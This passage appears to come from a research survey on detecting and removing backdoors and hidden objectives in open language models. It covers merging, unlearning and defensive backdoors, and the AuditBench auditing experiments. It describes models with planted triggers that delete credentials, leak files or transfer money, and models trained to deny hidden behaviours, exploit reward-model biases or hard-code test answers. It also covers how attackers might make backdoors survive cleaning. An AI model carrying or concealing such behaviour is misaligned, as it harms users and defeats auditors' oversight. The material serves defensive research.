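In the one-weight model from the discussion of clean fine-tuning, w was 5 and the planted reply won whenever its score was above 1. If w is 0 in the clean model, merging the two models equally gives w = 2.5, and the backdoor still works. The clean model's share would have to be more than 80% to disable the backdoor. Merging may work better in a large network because the trigger's signal passes through many layers, and each can weaken it a little.

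Lethe also picks out keywords in the user's prompt and adds their dictionary definitions to it, to draw the model's attention away from any trigger. Merging accounts for most of the drop in attack success. Against a multi-word trigger on Llama-2, merging alone reduced attack success from 100% to 12.9%, and adding the definitions reduced it to 3.1%.

In Chen and colleagues' main classification tests, which covered three models and five attacks, Lethe cut attack success to 7% or less in every case. It did less well on a chatbot backdoor triggered by a scenario spread over several turns, such as a mention of a bank followed by one of robbery. On a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, attack success fell from 75% to 16%. This kind of trigger is closer than a fixed word to the conditions that would activate a hidden agenda.

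An attacker who expects the merge can prepare for it by training a clean model and subtracting it from the backdoored one. Chen and colleagues tried this. The attack success rate after Lethe is 15.3% in their results table but 8.59% in their text. Both figures are higher than the 3.1% for the unprepared backdoor, but far below the original 100%.

A downloader may lack the clean data or trustworthy base model that Lethe requires. The data is easier to replace. When Chen and colleagues used 1,600 examples written by GPT-5 instead, the attack succeeded 6.7% of the time, although accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 92.9% to 86.2%. But if someone tampered with the base model, both models in the merge contain the backdoor. In the one-weight model, w would be 5 in both, so every weighted average would also be 5.

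### Unlearning one backdoor can weaken others

A defender without a clean model might still be able to exploit what backdoors have in common. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied eight backdoors in six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The eight effects were switching the output to French or German, making it cheerful or gloomy, changing it to capitals or lower case, and writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

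The team unlearned one backdoor at a time by training for 20 steps on web text. In 1% of the passages, they inserted that backdoor's trigger, followed by the passage's normal continuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also stopped the French one. Training for as long on text without triggers had no such effect, so the result wasn't ordinary forgetting.

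The two fixed sentences were much harder to remove this way. In Llama-3.1-8B, both still worked nearly all the time after the team unlearned the other types of backdoor. Unlearning the "Bob" sentence also left the French backdoor almost intact.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each unlearning run changed the output of every attention head and feed-forward block on prompts containing a given trigger. They compared two runs by adding up the differences:

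distance = Σ |d₁ − d₂|

For each component, d₁ is the average change from unlearning the trigger's own backdoor, and d₂ is the change from unlearning a different one. A smaller distance between them went with lower attack success. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.7 in Gaperon. Attack success typically stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. A downloader can't use this distance to check for hidden backdoors, because calculating it requires knowing the trigger.

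The Gaperon models are useful here because their French and German backdoors date from pre-training. In the 8-billion-parameter model, unlearning either one removed the other and also weakened the lower-case backdoor that Bouger and colleagues had added later. A defender might therefore be able to weaken a backdoor by unlearning one that was added at a later stage of training.

However, all the main triggers had the same form, so the models may have just learned to ignore three odd words in a row. To check this, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for cheerful text with ten owl emojis. Unlearning the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but unlearning the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. This test doesn't settle the question, because unlearning either backdoor had only weakly affected the other even when their triggers looked alike.

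### Planting a second backdoor in order to unlearn it

Someone who downloads a model doesn't know of a backdoor to unlearn, so they would have to plant one. Huang, Puri and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (August 2026). The model acted as an agent in a simulated environment, with tools to manage files, email and a bank account.

In the first phase, the researchers acted as attackers and planted backdoors. Each trigger was the user's city, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request or a formal writing style. The response was a harmful action, such as deleting login keys, emailing a file to an outsider or transferring money. The backdoors usually activated on nearly every task with the trigger and almost never without it.

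In the second phase, they acted as the defender and planted another backdoor with a different trigger and action. This defensive backdoor failed to take hold in 15 of 115 attempts, so the paper's headline figure of 56% erased refers to the other 100.

| What happened to the original backdoor | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Erased (attack success under 5%) | 56 |
| Rerouted (the model recognised the trigger but rarely took the original action) | 19 |
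| Partly working | 10 |
| Still working at least half the time | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the original trigger now set off the defensive backdoor's action at least half the time. This happened mostly when both backdoors used the same type of trigger, such as two languages. In such pairs, the original action never survived in full. The researchers had trained the model to announce each trigger with a phrase shared by all triggers of that type. Planting the defensive backdoor probably changed what the model did after that phrase. Rerouting the original trigger to a harmless action would be almost as good as erasure, but a real defender would have to guess the right type of trigger.

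Whether a backdoor survived also depended on how the attacker made the training examples. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived with 54% to 77% attack success and planted them again, using example sessions written by Qwen3.7-Max instead of Kimi-K2.5. Both versions worked 100% of the time at first. Planting a defensive backdoor then erased four of the five new versions. Five cases are too few for a general rule, but they show that backdoors that work equally well at first can differ greatly in how well they survive.

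In the third phase, the researchers unlearned the defensive backdoor. They trained the model on prompts containing its trigger, paired with sessions in which the model took no harmful action. In one version, the model completed the user's task as if the trigger weren't there. In the other, it announced the trigger, refused the harmful action and then completed the task. The original backdoor's attack success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the first version and 14 of 18 with the second.

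These results are better than those from the second phase, and ordinary task success fell by only about four percentage points in the first version. But the 40 runs included relatively few original backdoors that had fully survived the second phase, so there is less evidence about the backdoors that are hardest to remove.

Huang and colleagues also did a preliminary check, in eight cases, of whether different backdoors change the same weights. They listed the 50,000 weights that changed most when they planted each backdoor. The lists for the original and defensive backdoors overlapped by 0.2% to 9.4%. This is far more than chance would produce in a model with 8 billion parameters, but the amount of overlap didn't clearly separate the backdoors that survived from those that didn't.

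### Recognising a trigger and acting on it

The announcements let Huang and colleagues measure recognition and execution separately. Recognition is the share of triggered prompts on which the model announces the trigger, and execution is the share on which it takes the planted action. When they taught the model to announce the trigger and refuse, harmful actions fell to zero or nearly zero, but recognition of the defensive trigger stayed at 100% in the three models where they checked it. So a model can have an attack success rate of zero and still detect the trigger every time.

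A model that still recognises a trigger may need to relearn only the action for the backdoor to work again. Huang and colleagues don't report testing whether further training restores the original backdoors, so they haven't shown whether decontamination removes them or only suppresses them.

They examined one cleaned model with the J-lens, a tool that estimates which words an intermediate layer's activity makes more likely. The original trigger, a range of internet addresses, set off a money transfer. Just after the hidden behavior was planted, trigger-related words dominated the J-lens readings in layers 24 to 35. After decontamination, words from a normal answer dominated in the final layers, but some trigger-related words were still among the ten most strongly promoted.

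This trace comes from a single example and is only weak evidence that the backdoor survived. Before the cleaning, trigger-related words were also prominent when the model processed a harmless address, which didn't activate the backdoor. Still, some of the backdoor's internal activity remained after the model's behaviour had returned to normal.

Someone who downloads a model couldn't measure recognition this way, because no sensible attacker would train it to announce "Magic location detected!" before misbehaving. The announcements may also have made decontamination easier. Every backdoor in the experiment made the model announce the trigger and then act, and a model that unlearns this pattern for one trigger may also lose it for others. A backdoor without an announcement might have less in common with the defender's own backdoor.

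### When the attacker plants several

An attacker can also plant more than one backdoor. Huang and colleagues trained models with two, three or four at once, then added a defensive backdoor. This erased 28 of the 78 planted backdoors (36%), compared with 56% of those planted alone. Most of the increase in surviving backdoors came from ones that were rerouted or partly working.

Unlearning the defensive backdoor still helped. In a follow-up on models where an original backdoor had survived, it reduced the attack success rate to below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

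The researchers also considered a defender who discovers one of the attacker's own triggers and unlearns that backdoor directly. This cleared 52 of the 60 other backdoors planted alongside it (87%). Unlearning the internet-address trigger helped least, and in one model a backdoor triggered by French still caused money transfers 100% of the time afterwards. Removing one backdoor is therefore a good reason to expect that others from the same attacker are weaker, but not a reason to stop looking for them.

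### Why a high average is not proof for one model

After decontamination, the downloader can test only the backdoor that they planted themselves. In all 40 of Huang and colleagues' runs, the planted backdoor's attack success rate ended at 2% or less, but in five of them the original backdoor's rate was still 5% or more. The downloader therefore can't tell from unlearning the planted backdoor whether the original one is gone too.

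An attacker can try several backdoors and release the one that survives best, so 35 successes in 40 may overstate the chance that a particular backdoor has gone. An estimate of 88% would be reasonable if the attacker had picked a backdoor at random from the ones in the experiment. If each has a one-in-eight chance of surviving and the outcomes are independent, an attacker who tries ten has a 74% chance of finding at least one that survives. The defender can make this harder by keeping the choice of defensive backdoor secret, but the attacker can test against many different ones.

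The backdoors in these experiments also had narrow effects, such as an insult, a wrong category or a bank transfer. BD-VAX failed when its practice backdoors produced a different kind of response from the real one, and unlearning a backdoor that switches the language did little to remove one that outputs a fixed sentence. Nobody has shown that unlearning practice backdoors like these would remove a hidden loyalty that takes a different form in each conversation.

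Purifying a suspect model can still be worthwhile for someone who has to use it. Merging is a good option if they have a clean base, because Lethe left accuracy almost unchanged on models that had no backdoor. They would probably end up with a safer model, but they couldn't measure how much safer.

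## What unlearning research says about removal

Someone who cleans a suspect model without knowing what was planted can't check whether it is gone. Researchers can make this check when they study unlearning, which is training or editing meant to make a model lose specific knowledge or behaviour, such as facts that would help with a cyberattack. They choose the facts, confirm that the model can produce them, apply a method, and then try hard to get the facts back. If edits usually only hide facts that researchers chose themselves, a downloader should be wary of assuming that an edit has deleted something nobody has identified.

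### Three ways to make a model forget

Most methods need examples of what the model should lose, the forget set, and examples of what it should keep, the retain set. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so that the loss goes up instead of down. On its own this quickly damages the whole model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, therefore used a version called gradient difference, which also trains normally on the retain set:

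loss = −L_forget + α L_retain

The loss on an answer is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives it. Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.01 raises the loss from 0.1 to 4.6, and lowering it to 0.0001 raises the loss to 9.2, so there is no natural stopping point. The objective also depends only on the model's output, so a model that computes the answer and suppresses it just before the output scores as well as one that no longer contains it.

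Representation misdirection, or RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity instead:

loss = ‖h(x_f) − cu‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h(x) is the activation vector in a chosen layer, h₀(x) is the same vector in the original model, u is a random direction and c is a fixed length. The first term pushes activations on forget-set text x_f towards a meaningless vector. The second keeps activations on retain-set text x_r close to their original values. To satisfy both, the model has to distinguish the two kinds of text, so it must still recognise the topic it is supposed to forget.

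A third approach subtracts a task vector, the change in weights that comes from training on a task. The researcher trains the model further on the very behaviour they want to remove, then moves the weights in the opposite direction:

τ = θ_after − θ_before

θ_new = θ_before − ατ

In the one-weight model from the discussion of clean fine-tuning, the backdoor has w = 5. Suppose training on triggered examples raises w to 5.5. Then τ is 0.5, and subtracting it from the original weight with α = 10 brings w to 0. In a real network, this works only if reversing the change that strengthens the behaviour removes the behaviour without disturbing much else.

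### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger give an exact definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and imagine training the same model in a world where the other year was correct. If unlearning has truly removed the answer, nobody could tell from the weights which world the model came from. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

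where Y is the answer, θ is the weights, U is the unlearning method and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition carries over neatly to a planted objective. Let Y be the politician an attacker chose. The objective is gone if the cleaned weights give no clue to which politician it was.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a relearning test. They unlearn a collection of facts, retrain the model on some of them (T), and test it on the rest (V). The facts have to be independent, so that learning when a treaty was signed, for example, doesn't help the model guess when an unrelated bridge opened. If retraining on T restores the model's accuracy on V, the model must still have stored V, because it couldn't have learned V from T. The retraining presumably undoes whatever was hiding both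 sets.

In earlier tests, researchers retrained models on the forgotten facts and counted the training steps until the models answered correctly again. This made it hard to tell whether a model was recovering a fact or learning it from scratch, and researchers had not agreed on how few steps counted as fast.

Deeb and Roger ran their test mainly on Llama 3 8B, using the years of 20th-century events, general exam questions, and questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157 others. The methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, set so that performance on other material fell by no more than 5%. They then calculated

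recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

Every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% for facts learned in pre-training. For instance, if the original model scored 80%, the unlearned model scored at least 70.4%. Lucky guesses inflate the recovery rate a little. On a four-choice test, a model that knew nothing would score 25%, which is a recovery rate of 31%. If we count only accuracy above chance, the unlearned model in this example would have kept about 83% of the original's knowledge.

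A high recovery rate is strong evidence that the facts were still in the model, but a low rate is weaker evidence that they were gone, because another attack might have recovered them.

Retraining text doesn't have to resemble the forgotten material. *BLUR* (2025) retrained models that had undergone unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB, and measured how many words their answers shared with the answers they had given before unlearning. The overlap increased even after training on barely related text, though related text worked better. Lorem ipsum text helped only marginally. Some of the increase may come from restoring the model's ability to write coherently, since a model that has been producing gibberish will share more words with any sensible answer once it writes sentences again. The results of Deeb and Roger's test are harder to explain that way, because it scores the choice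 of a specific fact.

### Rounding, rewording and looking inside

Quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to lower precision, can also bring forgotten material back. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average, but 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. These methods tend to change the weights very little, so rounding can undo the changes. This is probably why censorship returned in the 8-bit version of R1-1776.

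Prompting can sometimes recover facts that a model seemed to have unlearned. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested four unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts about fictional authors. The methods achieved varying degrees of forgetting on the benchmark's standard questions, but prompts designed to draw out the facts still succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.5% without unlearning.

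*Watch the Weights* (2025) derived directions from the change in a model's weights and monitored the model's internal activity along them. On three unlearned models, this method detected 36.21% to 95.42% of queries about the forgotten content, with few false alarms. Steering partly restored hazardous knowledge in a model unlearned with RMU. So a model can give no useful answer about a topic and still show distinctive internal activity in response to it, much as Huang and colleagues' cleaned models still recognised triggers they no longer acted on.

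A negative readout is weaker evidence than a positive one, because a model can retain knowledge that a probe misses. Deeb and Roger note that simple probes on models unlearned with RMU fail to recover the answers with high accuracy, yet carefully worded prompts can still get those models to give the answers.

After these results, developers tried to make unlearning resist retraining. One method, TAR, simulates tampering during training, and another, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's activations when the forbidden topic comes up. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Che and colleagues (2025) found circuit breaking the most resistant of the methods they compared, while TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. Even so, fine-tuning for a few hundred steps or fewer could consistently undo existing techniques.

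### Inside 23 unlearned models

Most of this work inferred what a model still stored from the knowledge that came back. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) looked for the mechanism in models that other people had unlearned and published. Shone was in the Anthropic Fellows Program. The two studied neurons, the individual channels of the feed-forward blocks. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation.

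新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an account from the Chinese technology press, reports that the researchers scored 23 unlearned models in two ways on WMDP-cyber, the benchmark's set of 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions. The standard way asks the model to choose A, B, C or D, and some models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The other way removes the letters and compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer.

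Scored by probability, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning, even if they no longer chose its letter. This score probably overstates how much detailed knowledge remained, because some correct answers may be easy to pick out from their wording alone. But in several of the models, returning a few dozen of each model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state was enough to put some of the suppressed answers back in first place.

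Unlearning hid the models' knowledge in two main ways. Gradient ascent, NPO, its variant SimNPO and TAR blocked the correct answer near the output, after it seemed to have formed partway through the layers. Neurons that are normally active on all text became 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times as active in models trained with TAR.

Other methods worked more like a backdoor. Text about cybersecurity acted as a trigger that disrupted the model's internal computation. These methods looked most successful on the standard test, so an auditor relying on that test would have given the highest ratings to models that had learned a new hidden trigger.

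For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, unlearning had shifted the activations in a common direction on cybersecurity questions. Removing that direction raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. If the starting figures, both below half, cover the same questions as the count of 14, these models weren't among the 14, and that count of models that had hidden their knowledge is too low.

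By contrast, erasing a fact usually means changing many neurons. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap traced how models recall individual facts. For 15 of the 18 facts tested, according to 新智元, erasing the fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons. When they disrupted the neurons used to recall García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another Latin American writer. It had lost the particular fact and gave an answer that fitted the remaining clues. Unlearning had produced no such change on most questions in the 14 models that still ranked the right answers first.

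Individual neurons also serve several functions. One in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both to answers about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and to answers about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Deleting that neuron to remove hacking knowledge would also weaken the model's recall of the Gospel's author. Training is therefore more likely to produce a switch that blocks a topic, because that is easier than separating the topic from everything it shares neurons with.

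### Unlearning a planted behaviour

Facts are only a stand-in for a hidden agenda, so experiments on unlearning backdoors are more directly relevant. In early work described in *The Unseen Threat* (2026), Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) trained models on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, then used unlearning methods to remove the influence of the poisoned ones. The models should then have resembled ones trained only on the clean examples, but effects of the attack remained. They concluded that unlearning can't fully clean a poisoned model.

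Their defender had the advantage of knowing which data was poisoned. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) consider the more realistic case in which the defender finds only some of it. Even retraining from scratch, normally the gold standard for unlearning, then fails because the undetected examples reintroduce the backdoor. Someone who downloads an open model usually has none of the training data.

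A later experiment went much better. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025) applied task vectors to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Its method, TBAR, first strengthens the backdoor by training the backdoored model on a small set of triggered images with the attacker's chosen label. It then subtracts the resulting change in the weights. The researchers try several values of α and keep the one that best removes the backdoor while preserving accuracy.

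The first tests of TBAR used three kinds of trigger on three image datasets, with 3% of the training images poisoned. With 2,000 triggered examples, TBAR reduced attack success from over 91% to under 2% in all nine cases, and the models kept about 96% of their accuracy on average.

They then backdoored whole CLIP models with 500,000 image-caption pairs and compared TBAR with defences that fine-tune on clean data. The table gives attack success rates for the larger of the two CLIP models. CleanCLIP was the strongest of the clean-data defences.

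| Trigger | Before | CleanCLIP | TBAR with the real trigger | TBAR with a reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch | 99.93% | 1.38% | 0.14% | 15.28% |
| Faint noise | 99.94% | 0.27% | 0.19% | 1.20% |
| Slight warping | 99.80% | 0.07% | 0.19% | 0.00% |
| Patch optimised against CLIP | 99.97% | 73.63% | 0.14% | Not possible |

CleanCLIP nearly matched TBAR on the three simpler attacks, and the two methods differed clearly in attack success only on the optimised patch. However, CleanCLIP used 100,000 examples to TBAR's 1,500. Accuracy fell from about 75% in the original model to between 69% and 71% with CleanCLIP, and to between 73% and 74% with TBAR.

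The last column is the most interesting for a downloader because the method doesn't require knowing the trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues used a tool called DECREE, which searches for a small pattern that makes many images look nearly the same to the model. They added this pattern to clean images, recorded the label the model gave each one, and used these labeled images as their triggered examples. The real backdoor kept getting weaker even after the reconstructed trigger stopped working, so they increased α for about ten more steps, provided accuracy stayed above a set limit. A defender could follow that rule without seeing the real trigger.

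The method fails if the search finds nothing, as happened with the optimised patch. The search also looks for a pattern that sends every image to nearly the same place, which describes a simple image backdoor well but not a secret loyalty. A search can adjust pixels gradually, but words and situations don't change in small steps.

Gradient ascent also worked well here, contrary to Pawelczyk and colleagues' findings on smaller models. Abdelraheem and colleagues suggest that the backdoor is more separate from ordinary skills in large pre-trained models. One or two passes through the data were about right, but accuracy often fell sharply with further passes. A defender working from a reconstructed trigger could easily run too many.

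A task vector from one model can also work on another. Vectors from a backdoored ImageNet model cut attack success to about 5% or less in models trained on two other datasets with the same trigger, even when the attacker had chosen a different label. But in the worst case, the cleaned model lost about 16% of its accuracy. A library of vectors for known attacks might therefore help against attackers who reuse a known trigger, though not against one who invents a new trigger.

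All of these figures are attack success rates, so they leave open whether TBAR removed the backdoors or only suppressed them.

### Models that never learned the material

The clearest comparison for an unlearned model is a model that never had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues built several, each with 6.9 billion parameters, by filtering text about dangerous biology out of the training data. Their strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of key terms, about 8% of the pre-training data. In a weaker version, a classifier reviewed some of these documents and kept the harmless ones.

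Models trained on data filtered to remove dangerous biology performed as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the removed material, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training could resist. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the filtered models gained no knowledge of dangerous biology, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

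These models show what to expect from a relearning test when the knowledge is absent. Recovery is slow and takes a lot of relevant text, and unrelated text has no effect. An unlearned model that recovers within a few hundred steps is clearly in a different state from these models.

Distillation can get closer to that state without starting from filtered data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues first trained a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material. The imitation was nearly perfect, but a little fine-tuning brought the unwanted ability back, so the ability had still been there. They then trained a new model, starting from random weights, on the outputs of an unlearned one. The new model learned the old one's visible behaviour without its hidden abilities, and resisted retraining much better.

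They also developed UNDO, a variant that needs less computing because the new model starts as a copy of the old one with random noise added to its weights. At its strongest setting, on small language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% as much computing. That would still be far too expensive for most people who download a trillion-parameter model.

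Distillation is appealing when the trigger is unknown. In the one-weight model, a new model starts with w = 0. If it learns only from answers to prompts without the trigger, w stays at 0 and the backdoor never forms. However, an objective that affects every answer could transfer to the new model, as the fondness for the United Kingdom did in Draganov and colleagues' experiment. Filtering the training text may not prevent this, since the filter in that experiment left the text that carried the preference.

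### From facts to objectives

A planted objective is probably as hard to remove as a fact, because the same kind of training produces both and unlearning usually rewards a model for its outputs, however it arrives at them. In both the models Shone and Dunlap studied and the sleeper agents that talked like pirates, a new response competed with an old one that was still available. Shone and Dunlap found the old answers blocked near the output, and the sleeper agents' backdoor returned once further training removed the pirate speech.

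Deeb and Roger's 88% applies to facts from pre-training, but most planted objectives come from a short period of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned the model on invented birthdays, and their results suggest that knowledge taught this way is harder to recover after unlearning. Tests that use such knowledge can therefore make an unlearning method look better than it is. The results are mildly encouraging for someone downloading a model, because a recently planted objective might be easier to delete than a fact from pre-training. They would be less reassuring about a backdoor planted during pre-training, like those in the Gaperon models.

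Relearning tests are also harder to interpret for objectives than for facts. A model can't work out the year of one event from the year of another, but examples of favouring a politician on taxes also teach it to favour that politician on defence. If the favouritism returns in situations the retraining didn't cover, the model may have remembered it or generalised from the new examples, so the auditor again needs a clean model for comparison.

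Fixed backdoors are an exception. Pairing the trigger "BadMagic" with the response "You are stupid!" is as arbitrary as a date. If an attacker planted several such pairs and a defender unlearned all of them, retraining the model on one pair and then testing it on the others would reasonably replicate Deeb and Roger's test.

A simple preference also takes much less information to specify than a body of knowledge, so even a model that never had it could learn it quickly. Casper and colleagues find this pattern in research on filtering training data. Removing a whole scientific field seems to give lasting protection, but removing examples of simpler tendencies, such as toxicity, doesn't. Fast relearning of an objective is therefore weaker evidence that some of it remained in the weights than fast relearning of a difficult subject would be.

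For a downloader who controls their own copy, the risk that a removed objective returns by accident matters more than the risk that someone retrains the model on examples of it. Ordinary fine-tuning, rounding the weights and unusual prompts have all brought back facts that a model had supposedly forgotten, so anyone who unlearns a known planted objective should repeat the removal test under each of these conditions. Gradient ascent, RMU and task vectors can't be used on an unknown objective, because they all need examples of what the model should lose.

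## Steering or disturbing a model to expose what it hides

An auditor can't make a model unlearn an objective they have never seen, but an edit might make the model reveal it. Some planted objectives combine a tendency to act in a certain way with something that conceals it, such as training to deny the tendency or to behave well in tests. If an edit weakens the concealment but not the tendency, the objective may show up in ordinary conversation. The auditor needs to know roughly how models conceal things, but not the trigger or the planted behaviour.

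Making a model more honest won't expose every planted objective. A model that answers "BadMagic" with an insult isn't suppressing that insult on other prompts, so more honesty shouldn't trigger it. The approach suits models that can describe their own objective, or that behave differently when a conversation looks like a test.

### The 2025 auditing game

Much of this work goes back to an exercise that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025. Four teams of people investigated a model with a hidden objective, and three found it. The model exploited biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and concealed this.

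In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt this model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They trained it on documents describing 52 biases, such as a preference for answers that end with a film recommendation. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to deny doing so.

Marks and colleagues had found two prompting methods that got around the model's denials. Asking the model to write the user's next message revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to continue a third-person text about "the assistant" revealed something in 11.4%. Both rates were close to zero on the rebuilt model. But one internal feature, found with a sparse autoencoder, became active whenever the model exploited a bias. An auditor might not have recognised its significance, because the same feature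 also responds to chemistry and machine learning in the original Llama. Still, the feature shows that a trace of the biases remained inside the model after it was trained not to reveal them in conversation.

### Steering towards honesty or confession

Three months later, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested on a much larger scale whether access to a model's internals helps an auditor. One tool was a steering vector for honesty. To build it, the researchers ran the model on two copies of a conversation, one ending with an honest answer and the other with a deceptive one, and recorded the residual stream at the last token in layer 40 of 80. The vector is the difference between the two recordings. They then multiplied it by a strength α and added it at every token while the model answered the auditor's questions.

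They built a second vector from prefills, which are opening words that an auditor writes for the model's reply. The vector is the average difference between the model's activations after the start of a confession and after a bland opening such as "I'd be happy to help with that." Adding it should push the model towards confessing without the auditor having to write the opening.

The strength α was 0.75 for honesty and 1.25 for confession. The researchers chose these values using 12 of the models, based on whether the answers gave evidence of the planted behaviour and remained coherent. Neither criterion penalises answers that admit to behaviour the model doesn't have.

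### AuditBench

AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in nearly every conversation. Others are narrower. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another has a secret loyalty to Russia, whose interests it slightly favours in policy discussions.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that displayed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour.

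Sheshadri and colleagues also trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. One was supervised fine-tuning on conversations from which they had removed any confession. The other, called KTO, rewarded answers that concealed the behaviour and penalised answers that confessed it. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them gave 56 models. They report that without this training, the transcript models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and the document models on about 51%. After KTO, the rates were about 1% and 2%.

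The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another model judged any of them right. Each configuration had 16 runs on each of the 56 models, or 896 runs in total.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the investigator succeeded about 37% of the time with chat alone. The researchers later found that 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had taught models to write the user's lines. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran everything, and the success rate was then 35.5%.

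| Tool given to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Prefills, user messages or text completion, with the investigator writing each input | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Automated prefills | 51.6% |
| Automated user messages | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. They use the tricks in the second row, but another AI model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, runs them and returns the results. Automation therefore made more difference than the tricks themselves.

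The five tools that use the model's internals helped mainly with the easier models. These tools were the two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which turns a middle layer's activity into likely next words) and activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's activations in words). On document models with the milder training against confession, they averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On transcript models with the same training against confession, they made almost no difference (34.4% compared with 33.5%). On models trained with KTO, they were between three and four points worse than chat.

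Activation oracles and confession steering worked best of the five. On one of the easier models, whose hidden behaviour is scepticism of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 1 with chat alone. But automated prefills and automated text completion each succeeded in 15 runs, so the investigator didn't need the weights even on this model.

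The hardest models were trained on transcripts and then with KTO. Success on these averaged 22.2%, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. This is a problem for someone who has downloaded a model, because an attacker hiding an objective would presumably choose a similar combination. The document models were trained on descriptions of their own behaviour, which they can repeat, and an attacker has no reason to supply such descriptions.

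The most encouraging result for an auditor who doesn't know the trigger comes from the model that flatters Anthropic staff. When the automated tool made the model write user messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tried the same claim and saw that the model treated such users differently. The investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document model and 14 of 16 on the transcript model, both with the milder concealment training. No tool that used the model's internals helped expose this behaviour.

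The success rates overstate how much an auditor would learn in practice. A successful run can include up to nine wrong guesses along with the right one. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none.

### Why good evidence often failed to help

The researchers also tested each tool without the investigator, by giving its output to a judge. Tools that did well with the judge often failed to improve the investigator's results. In one test, the judge had a much easier task than the investigator, because it knew the planted behaviour and only had to say whether the output pointed to it, while the investigator had to think of the behaviour first.

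For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue to anyone who already knows how the model cheats. The investigator responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

Investigators also neglected useful tools. They never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When they used prefills, they often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

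Other tools distracted investigators from better approaches. Investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those who only had chat, and in half of these runs they used their questions to pursue Petri's suggestions, such as self-preservation.

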